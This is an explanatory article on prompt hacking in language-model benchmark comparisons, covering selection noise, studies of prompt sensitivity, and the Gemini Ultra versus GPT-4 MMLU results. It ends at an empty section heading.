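# Prompt hacking in model comparisons: tuning the prompt for one's own model and not for its rivals

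## What prompt hacking is and how it raises a score

Prompt hacking is a questionable practice in the evaluation of large language models. Developers try several prompts on their own model, keep the highest score, and compare it with the scores rival models got on a standard prompt. The comparison is uneven because only the developers' own model was tested with a prompt chosen to raise its score. Leech and colleagues included the practice in their 2024 catalogue of questionable practices in machine learning research.

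### From a question to a score

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with known answers. The test set is the questions the evaluator uses to compute the reported score. The most common score is accuracy, the share of those questions that the model answers correctly. Two benchmarks that come up often are MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many school and professional subjects, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

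The evaluator puts each test question into a prompt template, which is the fixed text and layout around the question. A typical template, from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), contains the question's category, the question with four lettered options, an instruction to think step by step, and an instruction to end with a line of the form "Answer: X". The step-by-step instruction makes this a chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt, meaning that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Many evaluators also put solved examples before the question, and a prompt with five of them is called a 5-shot prompt. Another method, which takes more compute, is to sample many chains of thought per question and combine their answers by a stated rule. With 32 chains, this is labelled CoT@32.

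A program has to find the answer in the model's output. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), which compares extraction rules on models that reason at length, counts a response as wrong whenever the rule finds no answer in it. A model can therefore solve the problem but lose the point because it wrote the answer in an unexpected form. A prompt that specifies the form recovers the point without making the model any better at the subject.

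A benchmark fixes the questions and the correct answers. Unless its rules say otherwise, the evaluator can choose the prompt's wording, the number and selection of solved examples, the chain-of-thought setting and the rule for extracting answers. Evaluation software supplies a default prompt, but changing it takes a minute. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) gives five versions of the same multiple-choice task: a plain request for the letter of the correct option, a version with the instruction moved in front of the question, one with three solved examples, one with an instruction to think step by step, and one with only the question and the words "The answer is". Any of the five would look normal in a paper's appendix. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the templates with and without chain-of-thought differ by a single line.

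### Choosing the prompt after seeing the scores

This freedom turns into prompt hacking when someone sees the scores and then picks the prompt that makes their own model look best, without running the same search for the comparators (the rival models or baselines in the same table). In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try one statistical analysis after another until a result counts as significant. In both cases the report leaves out the other attempts, which may break no written rule.

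Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested prompt hacking on a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for searching and sorting. The leaderboard's software lets contributors set the prompt for their own model. The researchers used language models to help write about 40 plausible prompts for each of 11 tasks, then gave one model its best prompts and left the other five on their defaults. When bge-large was given its best prompts, it rose from fifth place to third.

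Prompt hacking can be unintentional. A developer may report the prompt that worked best during development, as Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out. *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (Silver, 2026) describes how small changes of wording over a long project end up fitting the prompt to the test set. To demonstrate the effect of wording, Silver searched for a good and a bad prompt for GPT-4.1 on ten planning problems. The good prompt, which asked the model to narrate a story, scored 80%. The bad one scored 30%, though it was the more conventional, with a step-by-step instruction and a sample of the output. Luck probably accounts for some of the gap, since each problem is worth ten points and Silver was looking for both extremes. Still, a reader who sees only the final prompt cannot tell how much searching went into it.

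It is hard to say how common the practice is at the leading companies. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says it is accepted that these companies use small tricks to raise their scores, and that the most common explanation is one-off prompts for particular evaluations. It gives no specific cases, so this is industry knowledge more than evidence. Sometimes the unequal treatment is visible in the published comparison, as when Google in 2023 compared a CoT@32 score for its Gemini Ultra with a 5-shot score for GPT-4.

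Prompt hacking has two other meanings. In computer security, it means attacking a model through its input, for instance with text that makes the model disregard its instructions. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, use it to mean adjusting the prompt until a language model, used as a research instrument, returns the finding the researcher wants.

### The three parts of a reported lead

Suppose the developers of model A search over prompts and report A's best score, while comparator B runs on its default prompt. Apart from ordinary sampling error, which can favour either model, the reported lead is a sum:

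reported lead = difference under equal treatment + tuning gain denied to B + selection noise

The difference under equal treatment is the lead that model A would keep on new questions if model B had received the same prompt search. A tuning gain is the lasting improvement that a better prompt gives a model, and B's was never measured because its prompt wasn't tuned. Selection noise is the part of A's best score among the prompts tried that comes from luck on these test questions and would vanish on new ones.

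Suppose model A scores 75% with its best prompt and model B scores 70% with the default prompt. On new questions, A's prompt would score 73%, so two points of its lead are selection noise. The same prompt search would have raised B to 73% as well, so the other three points come from tuning the prompt only for A. A matched comparison, in which every model gets the same prompting method or the same search for a good prompt, would have shown a tie.

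The possible gain from tuning depends on the task. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of text labeling with language models, reports that the best prompt beats the average of all reasonable prompts by five points or more on some tasks. Selection noise is easier to quantify because it can be calculated.

### Selection noise in numbers

Take 20 prompts that all have a true accuracy of 70%, meaning that each would get 70% right on an endless supply of similar questions. There is nothing to gain by choosing among them. On a test set of 500 questions their scores will scatter all the same, with a standard error of

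√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 percentage points.

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors, or 3.8 points, above the true value. The developer then reports 73.8% for a model whose accuracy is 70% with every prompt.

Choosing the prompt that scores best and reporting its score on the same data biases that score upward, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) stress in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that this bias does not come from training, since the model's parameters stay fixed throughout.

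Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated almost the same situation with 500 questions and equally good prompts, each with a true accuracy of about 60%. They tried between 3 and 50 prompts on one model and always 3 on an equally good comparator, and ran each setting 2,000 times.

| Prompts tried | Points by which the best score exceeds the true accuracy | Share of runs in which the model beats its equal |
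|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 48.3% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 62.1% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 76.4% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 86.3% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 94.0% |

The score inflation grows slowly after the first ten prompts, but the ranking of the models keeps getting less accurate. When one model is tested with 50 prompts and its rival with 3, the two look unequal almost every time, even if they are equally good.

Zhang and colleagues also tuned prompts for eleven real models on mathematics and law questions. The winning prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. The reference value is the expected score of a rule that spreads its choice over all the shortlisted prompts, so the gap includes both luck and any real advantage the top prompt had.

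The figure of 3.8 points is too high for most real searches, because all 20 prompts are tested on the same 500 questions. If the test set contains many easy questions, all 20 scores rise together, which doesn't affect which prompt wins. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) bases its model of selection on this distinction between error that all candidates share and error specific to each. When the errors of any two prompts correlate at ρ, the specific part has a standard error √(1 − ρ) times the full one. At a correlation of 0.75, the factor is 0.5, and the expected inflation falls from 3.8 to 1.9 points.

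An evaluator can check this correlation from the logs. At 70% accuracy, a correlation of 0.75 means that one prompt is right and the other wrong on about 10% of the questions. If their errors were independent, that figure would be 42%, which is a lot for two phrasings of the same request.

Real prompts also differ in quality, so the winner scores highest partly because it is a better prompt. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 prompts have a standard deviation of one point, about the same as the error peculiar to each prompt in the example. Hu and Tang's formula then puts the winner's measured score about 2.7 points above the average prompt's. Half of that gap is a real tuning gain and half is selection noise, but a reader can't separate the two from the score alone.

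A larger test set reduces selection noise but not the gain from tuning. Selection noise shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, from 1.9 points on 500 questions to just under 1 point on 2,000 and less than 0.4 on the roughly 14,000 test questions of MMLU. Hu and Tang also saw a smaller effect with more questions in experiments where Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored better. When the models used 16 questions to choose between versions, the final score exceeded the accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. A three-point gain from tuning stays at three points on a test set of any size, so a lead on a very large benchmark can be nearly free of luck and still come entirely from unequal prompting.

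### How often the winner changes

If luck plays this large a part among good prompts, a new sample of questions should often rank a different prompt first. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, using three small downloadable models, Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 20 prompts each for GSM8K and MMLU, drew five random subsets of 50, 100 or 200 questions, and ranked all 20 prompts on every subset.

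The overall order of the prompts was moderately stable. The average rank correlation between two subsets (1 would be an identical order) ranged from 0.28 to 0.76 with 50 questions and from 0.60 to 0.91 with 200. Bad prompts stayed at the bottom, but the good ones changed order, so first place was much less stable. For Qwen on MMLU with 200 questions, the rank correlation was 0.86, yet the five subsets produced four different winners. For Mistral on the same benchmark, they produced five.

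Du and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule, which penalizes prompts whose scores vary a lot between subsets. On GSM8K with 50 questions, it raised Qwen's accuracy on the subset not used to choose the prompt from 22.8% to 31.2%. In several other settings it made no difference or did slightly worse. Each setting had only five subsets of at most 200 questions, so the results apply more to the quick development trials in which developers usually pick their prompts than to a full run of MMLU.

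### An early form of the criticism

Researchers objected to this practice before it was called prompt hacking. Around 2020, language models became known for few-shot learning, the ability to do a new task after seeing a handful of solved examples. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that researchers had actually used many more examples, because they had chosen their prompts using large sets of held-out questions. Such a set, used to choose prompts and settings and kept separate from the test set, is now usually called a validation split. Their most extreme example was CLIP, an image classifier from OpenAI. Its developers presented its results as zero-shot, meaning with no examples at all, after tuning prompts and label names on a training set of 1.28 million images. The prompts alone had brought a gain of 5%.

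Perez and colleagues then tested prompt selection without the extra data. They used nine models, the largest of which was GPT-3, and 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. For each kind, they had about 12 candidate prompts and only five solved examples for choosing among them. One of their two selection methods, cross-validation, holds back each example in turn and checks how well the model predicts it from the other four.

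Both methods barely beat a random choice. The prompts they selected scored 5 to 7 points below the best one and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. For most model sizes, cross-validation improved on the average prompt in just 56% of cases. Some of the shortfall is selection noise, because Perez and colleagues identified the best prompt by its test accuracy. Even so, most of the advantage of a well-chosen prompt had come from data that was not counted under the label "few-shot".

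Perez and colleagues asked researchers to report every prompt they had considered and to count validation examples among the data a method uses. They also showed that leaving out validation examples can change a ranking, using training settings instead of prompts. ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on a suite of eight language tasks, had an average score of 77.3, ahead of two earlier methods at 76.8 and 74.1. When they chose two of ADAPET's settings using only the 32 training examples, its average dropped to about 73, behind both earlier methods.

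## How much the choice of prompt changes scores and rankings

Searching over prompts can raise a model's score only if different prompts produce different scores. The usual measure is the performance spread, a model's highest score minus its lowest across a set of equivalent prompts. Developers usually can't gain the whole spread, because their default prompt is rarely the worst in the set, but a wide spread means that a search could raise the score a lot.

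### How FormatSpread searches for the best and worst format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied formatting details that should not matter: colons, spaces, line breaks, capital letters and the numbering of options. Their tool, FormatSpread, takes a task's original format and uses a grammar (a set of rules for building formats out of parts) to generate equivalent ones.

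The basic unit of the grammar is a field, which consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A format joins several fields with a connecting string, such as a line break or two vertical bars. Lists of options also have a numbering style (1, A, a or Roman numerals) and a bracket style. The grammar varies the separators, connecting strings, numbering, brackets and capitalization. It does not change the wording of the descriptors, so "PASSAGE" can replace "Passage" but "Text" cannot. The content of the instruction and the solved examples also stays the same.

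Running every format on every question would be expensive. FormatSpread therefore treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each format is a machine, and its payout is its accuracy on the full dataset. The tool uses a method called Thompson sampling:

1. For each format, keep a beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible accuracy is. At the start, all of them centre on the accuracy of the original format.
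2. Draw one random value from each distribution and pick the format with the highest draw.
3. Run that format on a small batch of new questions. Add the number of right answers to the distribution's first parameter and the number of wrong answers to its second.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone, then spend the other half looking for the worst format in the same way, starting from the results so far.

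The method gives promising formats more and more questions and drops poor ones early. With 320 formats and a limit of 51,200 answers, its estimate was within one point of the true spread. Dividing the questions equally among the formats gave an estimate within four points.

The first half of the procedure is also an efficient way to do prompt hacking. Sclar and colleagues ran the full search on GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, for less than $10 per task on average.

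### What the early measurements found

Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten random prompt formats per task. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. On one task, writing the labels "comment" and "answer" in lowercase instead of capitals raised accuracy from 61% to 71%.

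Chance alone can't explain the median spread. If ten equally good formats were tested on 1,000 questions at 70% accuracy, the gap between the best and worst scores would average about 4.5 points with independent errors, or about 2.2 points with errors correlated at 0.75.

The format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, there was a 14% chance that a different format would put the other model ahead by at least two points. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. Significance tests therefore do little to rule out such reversals, because they only check whether the lead would hold on new questions with the same prompts.

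Good formats barely carried over from one model to another. A format that beat another on LLaMA-2-7B also beat it on LLaMA-2-13B in 57% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Similarly, for models trained on prompt templates, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that the best single template was the same across models on only about 30% of datasets. If developers tune a prompt on their own model and then run the comparator on the same prompt, the prompt has been optimized only for their own model.

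A search for the best format also can't rely on step-by-step improvement. Sclar and colleagues changed one detail of a format and then a second, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, which is what would be expected if the three scores were in random order. Trying many different formats is therefore a better strategy than refining one.

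### Rankings under paraphrased instructions

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of the instructions instead of their layout. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, covering 6.5 million combinations of question, model and prompt. A language model wrote about 200 paraphrases of the instructions for each of 25 tasks, and an annotator checked them.

To see whether the paraphrases agreed on the order of the models, they used Kendall's W:

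W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of prompts, n is the number of models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks over all prompts, and R̄ is the average of those sums. Suppose ten prompts each produce a ranking of three models. If all ten rankings agree, the rank sums are 10, 20 and 30, and W is 1. If the rankings disagree so much that the sums are 17, 20 and 23, W is 0.09.

On a task that asks for a word without a certain letter, W was only 0.271, so the order of the models depended heavily on the paraphrase. On a logical deduction task it was 0.913, and almost any paraphrase would have given the same ranking. Some of the disagreement is noise, because each prompt ran on only 100 questions and models with similar scores swap places easily.

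The same change in wording could help one model and hurt another in the same family. When the instruction asked for a word that "lacks" a letter instead of one that "excludes" it, Flan-T5-XL's score rose from 19% to 81%, while Flan-T5-large's fell from 54% to 12%.

Mizrahi and colleagues also compared the benchmark's own prompts with the paraphrases on four OpenAI models and ten tasks. The original prompts beat the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases, so they were reasonable defaults. The best paraphrase scored higher than the original, and 26 of the 40 differences were statistically significant. Choosing the best of ten finalists inflates these gains somewhat, but they are a better estimate of what a prompt hacker would gain than the spread across prompts is.

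### Does the sensitivity lie in the model or in the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. One common method, log-likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options as the next piece of text, rather than checking an answer the model has written. If the prompt asks for a full sentence such as "I have chosen option B", the bare letter becomes an unlikely continuation, and the comparison can favor the wrong option even though the model would have written the right answer. Other rigid methods look for an exact string and miss correct answers that are worded differently.

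The objection applies to both earlier studies. Sclar and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities of the valid answers. When they instead required the output to begin with the expected answer, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact string matching for the tasks from two of their three benchmarks.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 templates per benchmark. They scored the answers first by the usual rules and then with an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer means the same as the reference answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, switching to the judge cut the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates from 28 percentage points to 0.5. For the four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A careful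 rule can do as well as a judge. On the MATH benchmark, where the scoring software recognizes equivalent expressions, the rankings were already stable under the usual rules.

The objection is weaker on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rank correlation for the same four models was only 0.50 with the judge. The paper's headline figure of 0.90 for this benchmark includes three proprietary models. Human annotators also checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the questions, and the verdict was the same under all 12 templates for only 52% of them. A model's average can stay steady while individual answers change between right and wrong, because gains and losses cancel out.

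Even on ARC-Challenge, choosing the best of 12 templates would raise a model's reported score. If scores are roughly normal across templates, the best of 12 lies on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. With the judge, that is about 0.8 points for Gemma-2 and 1.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, including selection noise. This gain is far smaller than the early studies suggest, but it is enough to decide a close comparison.

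*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) also supports the objection. The researchers trained one model on English texts and another on Spanish translations of them, so both had seen the same facts. With log-likelihood scoring, the English model scored 5.3 points higher on a set of easy science questions, but the gap disappeared when the models had to write out their answers.

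Other evidence indicates that part of the sensitivity comes from the models. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge and switched off random sampling, but rewording a question still changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K questions, but it solved only 38.2% of them in every version and 99.2% in at least one. No single prompt could produce either extreme, because the best and worst wording can differ from question to question. Small effects also add up over about 20 versions per question. If each version independently made 4% of the correct answers wrong, more than half of those answers would be wrong in at least one of 20 versions.

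Two studies examined what happens inside models when the prompt changes. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that small open-weight models process prompts with the same meaning in increasingly different ways from layer to layer. Forcing the internal representations to match at one layer reduced the sensitivity. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured how combinations of words in a question affect the output of 50 open-weight models. Most of the important effects changed with the template even when the answer did not. Larger models and instruction-tuned models were less sensitive. But an internal change that leaves the answer intact doesn't affect a benchmark score, so these studies can't show how much a prompt search could raise a score.

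The source of prompt sensitivity matters less for prompt hacking than it might seem, because a prompt search can exploit both the scoring rule and the model. If the scoring rule is rigid, the search can gain points just by changing the form of the answers. Better scoring removes that gain, but not any gain that comes from the model itself.

### Commercial models in Brittlebench

Most of these studies relied on small or old models. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the latter with minimal reasoning. They changed the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that kept the correct answers the same, and split the variance of the results into two parts:

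total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions

Each result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance between questions reflects that some are harder than others, and the variance within questions reflects that the same question can get different results under different prompts. For example, if a model answers two questions under four prompts, and solves the first under all four but the second under only two, the total variance is 0.1875. Of this, 0.0625 lies between the questions and 0.125 within them, so the prompts account for two thirds of the variance.

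The prompts accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial models. Romanou and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits, because they ran each prompt only once and could not separate its effect from random variation between runs. The average score can also change little even when the prompts' share of the variance is large, because answers that flip from wrong to right offset those that flip from right to wrong.

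The changes in score are more useful for judging how much a prompt search could gain. For each type of variant, the table gives the difference in average accuracy, in points, between the worst and best variants when the prompt contains no solved examples. Padding means extra spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt, and additions are personas, emotional phrases or explanations.

| Model | Original score | Paraphrases | Padding | Additions | Largest loss from typos and other word-level changes |
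|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −0.4 to +0.1 | −1.9 to +1.5 | −1.6 to −0.6 | −6.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | −5.7 to −4.6 | −0.8 to +0.8 | −4.8 to −4.0 | −9.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | −0.5 to −0.2 | −5.4 to −2.0 | −0.8 to −0.3 | −7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | +1.8 to +3.2 | −21.6 to −3.3 | −14.8 to +1.8 | −9.4 |

Word-level changes lower the commercial models' scores the most, but a developer looking for a better score would not try typos. The paraphrase and padding columns are closest to a real prompt search. For Claude Opus 4.5, adding five spaces before and after the prompt raised the score from 78.6% to 80.1%, while adding quotation marks in the same places lowered it to 76.8%. A developer who tried all the padding variants and kept the best would have gained 1.5 points.

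The paraphrases are a less exact stand-in for a change of prompt, because they reword each question and not the template around it. They made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.5 but lowered GPT-5's score by about five points. The 95% interval for GPT-5's biggest paraphrase loss is wide, from 0.7 to 12.4 points, because the effect varied a lot between benchmarks.

The scoring method probably affected these results too. The software accepted only an answer letter inside a special tag. When the prompt included solved examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama-3.1-8B's average score fell to 10.7%, well below chance, so many of its responses must have lacked an answer the software could read.

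A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between nearly equal models. This figure excludes the commercial models. When the prompt had no solved examples, extra line breaks changed the ranking most, and its average rank correlation with the original was 0.63. For paraphrases, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89.

### Reasoning and newer models

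A model might depend less on the exact form of the prompt if it writes out its reasoning (chain-of-thought). Romanou and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 using prompts with typos, missing function words and extra spaces between words. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy on the original prompts from 92.0% to 93.0% and reduced the average loss from the changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The test did not include ordinary changes of template, so even this small effect may not extend to them.

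Results for newer models are mixed. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that rate a recorded sequence of actions against a written instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's ratings more stable across rewordings of the instruction, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6's less stable.

Rankings can also shift on tasks other than question answering. In *MEMO* (2026), language models played a simple form of poker under five prompts that gave the same rules in different styles, such as a gladiator theme and a spy mission, and the models' ranking changed with the style. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent alien creatures and scored how original the results were. The models were ranked under six nearly identical wordings of the prompt, and the rank correlation between pairs of wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Each model gave only ten responses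 to each new wording, so chance probably explains some of the disagreement.

On problems with a definite answer, the strongest models appear less sensitive to wording. *CombEval* (2026) gave models counting problems in two versions, one from a fixed template and one in more natural language. Every model's accuracy was similar on both, but GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were among the weaker models in the test, often solved a problem in one version and not the other. The newest and strongest models did so less often, so there is less to gain from searching for a better wording for them on problems of this kind.

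## How to check a published comparison for unequal prompting

A reader can check most published comparisons without running a model. Four questions, taken in this order, will find unequal prompting if the developers have disclosed their methods:

1. Which prompting method produced each number? The answer is usually in a label such as "5-shot" or "CoT@32", or in a footnote.
2. Is there a matched pair, meaning a score for each model under the same method? If so, use it instead of the headline figures.
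3. How did the developers choose the method, and on which questions? Choosing on the test set adds selection noise, the luck that would vanish on new questions. Choosing on a validation split does not.
4. Did the developers publish their prompts, so that other people can run the comparators on them?

Google's December 2023 launch of Gemini Ultra is a good case to practise on because Google published enough detail to answer most of these questions.

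### The method beside each number

In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts on it. They credited a "new benchmark approach" that lets the model think more carefully about difficult questions. A version of Google's product page that already advertises Gemini 1.5 shows the 90.0% beside 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4's score is labelled "5-shot" and "reported", so Google had copied a published figure. A footnote says that the earlier models' evaluations used different prompting techniques.

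*Gemini* (2023), the Gemini Team's technical report, lists the method behind Gemini Ultra's 90.0% as CoT@32. Gemini Ultra therefore answered each question 32 times, while GPT-4 answered each question once.

A table's labels are a better guide to how each model was prompted than the surrounding text. The Gemini Team writes that the previous best score on GSM8K, 92%, came from the same prompting technique as Gemini Ultra's 94.4%. But the team's own table shows that Gemini Ultra's score comes from a majority vote over 32 answers, while GPT-4's 92% comes from a 5-shot chain-of-thought prompt and extra training on solved examples.

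### The matched pairs

The technical report compares the two models on MMLU using the same prompting method for both, first with 5-shot prompts and then with CoT@32. With 5-shot prompts, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. With CoT@32, Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% and GPT-4 scored 87.29%. Google collected that GPT-4 score itself through OpenAI's API. The product page compares Gemini Ultra's higher score, from CoT@32, with GPT-4's lower score, from 5-shot prompts.

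This mixing explains only about a quarter of the 3.64-point headline lead. GPT-4 gains 0.89 points when it also uses CoT@32, which leaves a lead of 2.75 points. Selection noise is small on a benchmark with about 14,000 questions. The bigger problem is that the two matched pairs have different winners.

The scores on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, include only one matched pair. In the introduction to the technical report, the Gemini Team gives Gemini Ultra 62.4%, more than five points above the previous best. That score comes from a vote over 32 answers, while GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, answered once and scored 56.8%. With one answer each, Gemini Ultra scored 59.4%, which cuts its lead from 5.6 points to 2.6. On the business questions, Gemini Ultra beats GPT-4V by 62.7% to 59.3% with the vote but loses without it, scoring 56.7%. Pichai and Hassabis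 used the lower overall figure, 59.4%, in their announcement.

### How Google's CoT@32 rule works

The usual way to combine 32 chains of thought is to take the most common answer. The Gemini Team added a condition:

1. Sample 32 chains of thought and count how many end in each answer.
2. If the share of chains behind the top answer exceeds a threshold, give that answer.
3. Otherwise, discard the chains and give the greedy answer, which is the one the model finds most likely when it responds directly, without writing out any reasoning.

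Suppose the threshold is 60%. If 24 of the 32 chains end in option B, the consensus is 75% and the final answer is B. If only 12 do, the consensus is 37.5% and the greedy answer is used instead. The team reasoned that chains of thought can do more harm than good when a model's answers keep contradicting each other.

In an appendix, the team compares the full rule with its two ingredients. The table adds the 5-shot pair.

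| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| Greedy answer only | 84.0% | 84.2% | −0.2 |
| 32 chains, majority vote only | 85.0% | about 87.3% | about −2.3 |
| Full rule (CoT@32) | 90.04% | 87.29% | +2.75 |

Gemini Ultra wins under one of the four methods. The greedy scores are a tie, since a 0.2-point gap is well within sampling error even on 14,000 questions. The claim about human experts also depends on the full rule. The benchmark's creators estimate expert performance at 89.8%, and Gemini Ultra scores more than four points below that under every other method.

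The full rule differs from a plain vote only on questions where the chains disagree, so Gemini Ultra's five-point gain over the vote must come from those questions. If they made up a fifth of the test, the greedy answer would have to beat the vote on them by 25 percentage points. Gemini Ultra's written reasoning must often have led it away from a correct first answer. GPT-4 did not have this weakness, since the plain vote alone gave it the whole gain.

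The two 5-shot scores share only that label, because OpenAI produced GPT-4's 86.4% with its own setup. Google's greedy run of GPT-4 was 2.2 points lower, and the cause could be the prompt, the number of solved examples or a different version of the model. Competitors often measure a lower score for a model than its developers published, so looking up both is useful.

### How Google chose the method

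Google did better on the third question than its product page suggests. The Gemini Team disclosed the rule, ran GPT-4 under it, and set each model's threshold with the same small search on a validation split, not on the test questions. By these standards, the CoT@32 comparison in the technical report is fair, and only the comparison on the product page might count as prompt hacking.

The comparison may still favor Gemini Ultra, because the team's new rule corrects a fault that Gemini Ultra had and GPT-4 did not. The appendix covers the full rule and its two ingredients but no other candidates, so a reader can't tell whether the team tried more. GPT-4 might have gained as much from a rule designed around its own faults.

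The relevant row also depends on the intended use. The full rule requires 33 answers to every question, so the 5-shot or greedy scores are more relevant to someone who plans to ask a model once.

### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, soon designed such a method for GPT-4. *Steering at the Frontier* describes how Microsoft's researchers applied Medprompt, a prompting strategy they had developed for medical questions, to the whole of MMLU. Medprompt queries the model several times per question and combines the answers. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five queries and 89.56% with 20. The researchers then added simpler prompts and a procedure, run partly by GPT-4, for merging the two sets of answers. With this version, Medprompt+, GPT-4 scored 90.10%, just above Gemini Ultra's 90.04%. All of the work took a couple of days.

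The improvement from 86.4% to 90.10% is 3.7 points, about the size of the lead shown on Google's product page. Microsoft's chart attributes the 86.4% to GPT-4-1106, a version from November 2023, but OpenAI had published the same figure for the original GPT-4 that March. If Microsoft reused the old figure, part of the gain could come from the newer model rather than the prompting.

Microsoft's reply does not establish that GPT-4 was the better model. The difference of 0.06 points is about eight questions out of 14,000. Microsoft also had no Medprompt+ score for Gemini Ultra, which Google had not yet released to the public, so the comparison was as uneven as Google's, but in GPT-4's favor. Microsoft's post describes successive attempts on the complete benchmark, ending with the one that set the record, and mentions no separate questions for choosing among them. Outsiders could not repeat the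 last step at the time because it relied on confidence scores that OpenAI's public interface did not yet provide.

Microsoft also reran GPT-4 on other benchmarks from Google's table, mostly with simple prompts.

| Benchmark | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 in Google's report | GPT-4 in Microsoft's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.04% | 87.29% | 90.10% |
| GSM8K | 94.4% | 92.0% | 95.27% |
| MATH | 53.2% | 52.9% | 68.42% |
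| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4% | 67.0% | 87.8% |
| BIG-Bench-Hard (reasoning) | 83.6% | 83.1% | 89.0% |
| DROP (reading) | 82.4 | 80.9 | 83.7 |

Gemini Ultra beats GPT-4 in every row with Google's figures for GPT-4 and loses in every row with Microsoft's. On MATH, GPT-4 scored 15.5 points higher in Microsoft's test, which gave it no solved examples, than in Google's, which gave it four. That is a very large difference for a prompt to make, so a newer model version or a more lenient scoring rule may have contributed. Whatever the cause, a matching label such as "4-shot" does not guarantee that the rival model ran under good conditions. Searching for that model's highest published score is a useful extra check.

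### Why reading the prompts is not enough

Many researchers now publish their full prompts, and peer reviewers read them to judge how much tuning went on. This catches some problems, such as a prompt that contains information about the test questions. But Silver's two planning prompts for GPT-4.1 both look ordinary, even though one scored 30% and the other 80%. Silver doubts that a reviewer could tell how much tuning went into either one, or how much it had mattered.

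If the two prompts were equally good and their results independent, a gap this large on ten tasks would turn up in one direction or the other about 7% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The argument about reviewers holds even if the gap is due to chance, because it depends on what a reader can see in a prompt, not on how well the prompt works.

Running published prompts is more useful than just reading them. Silver passes on Nishanth Kumar's suggestion to have a language model paraphrase a paper's prompts and to report the results for the paraphrases beside the main ones. If almost any rewording lowers the score, the original wording was either lucky or heavily tuned.

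### Comparing a score with those from other prompts

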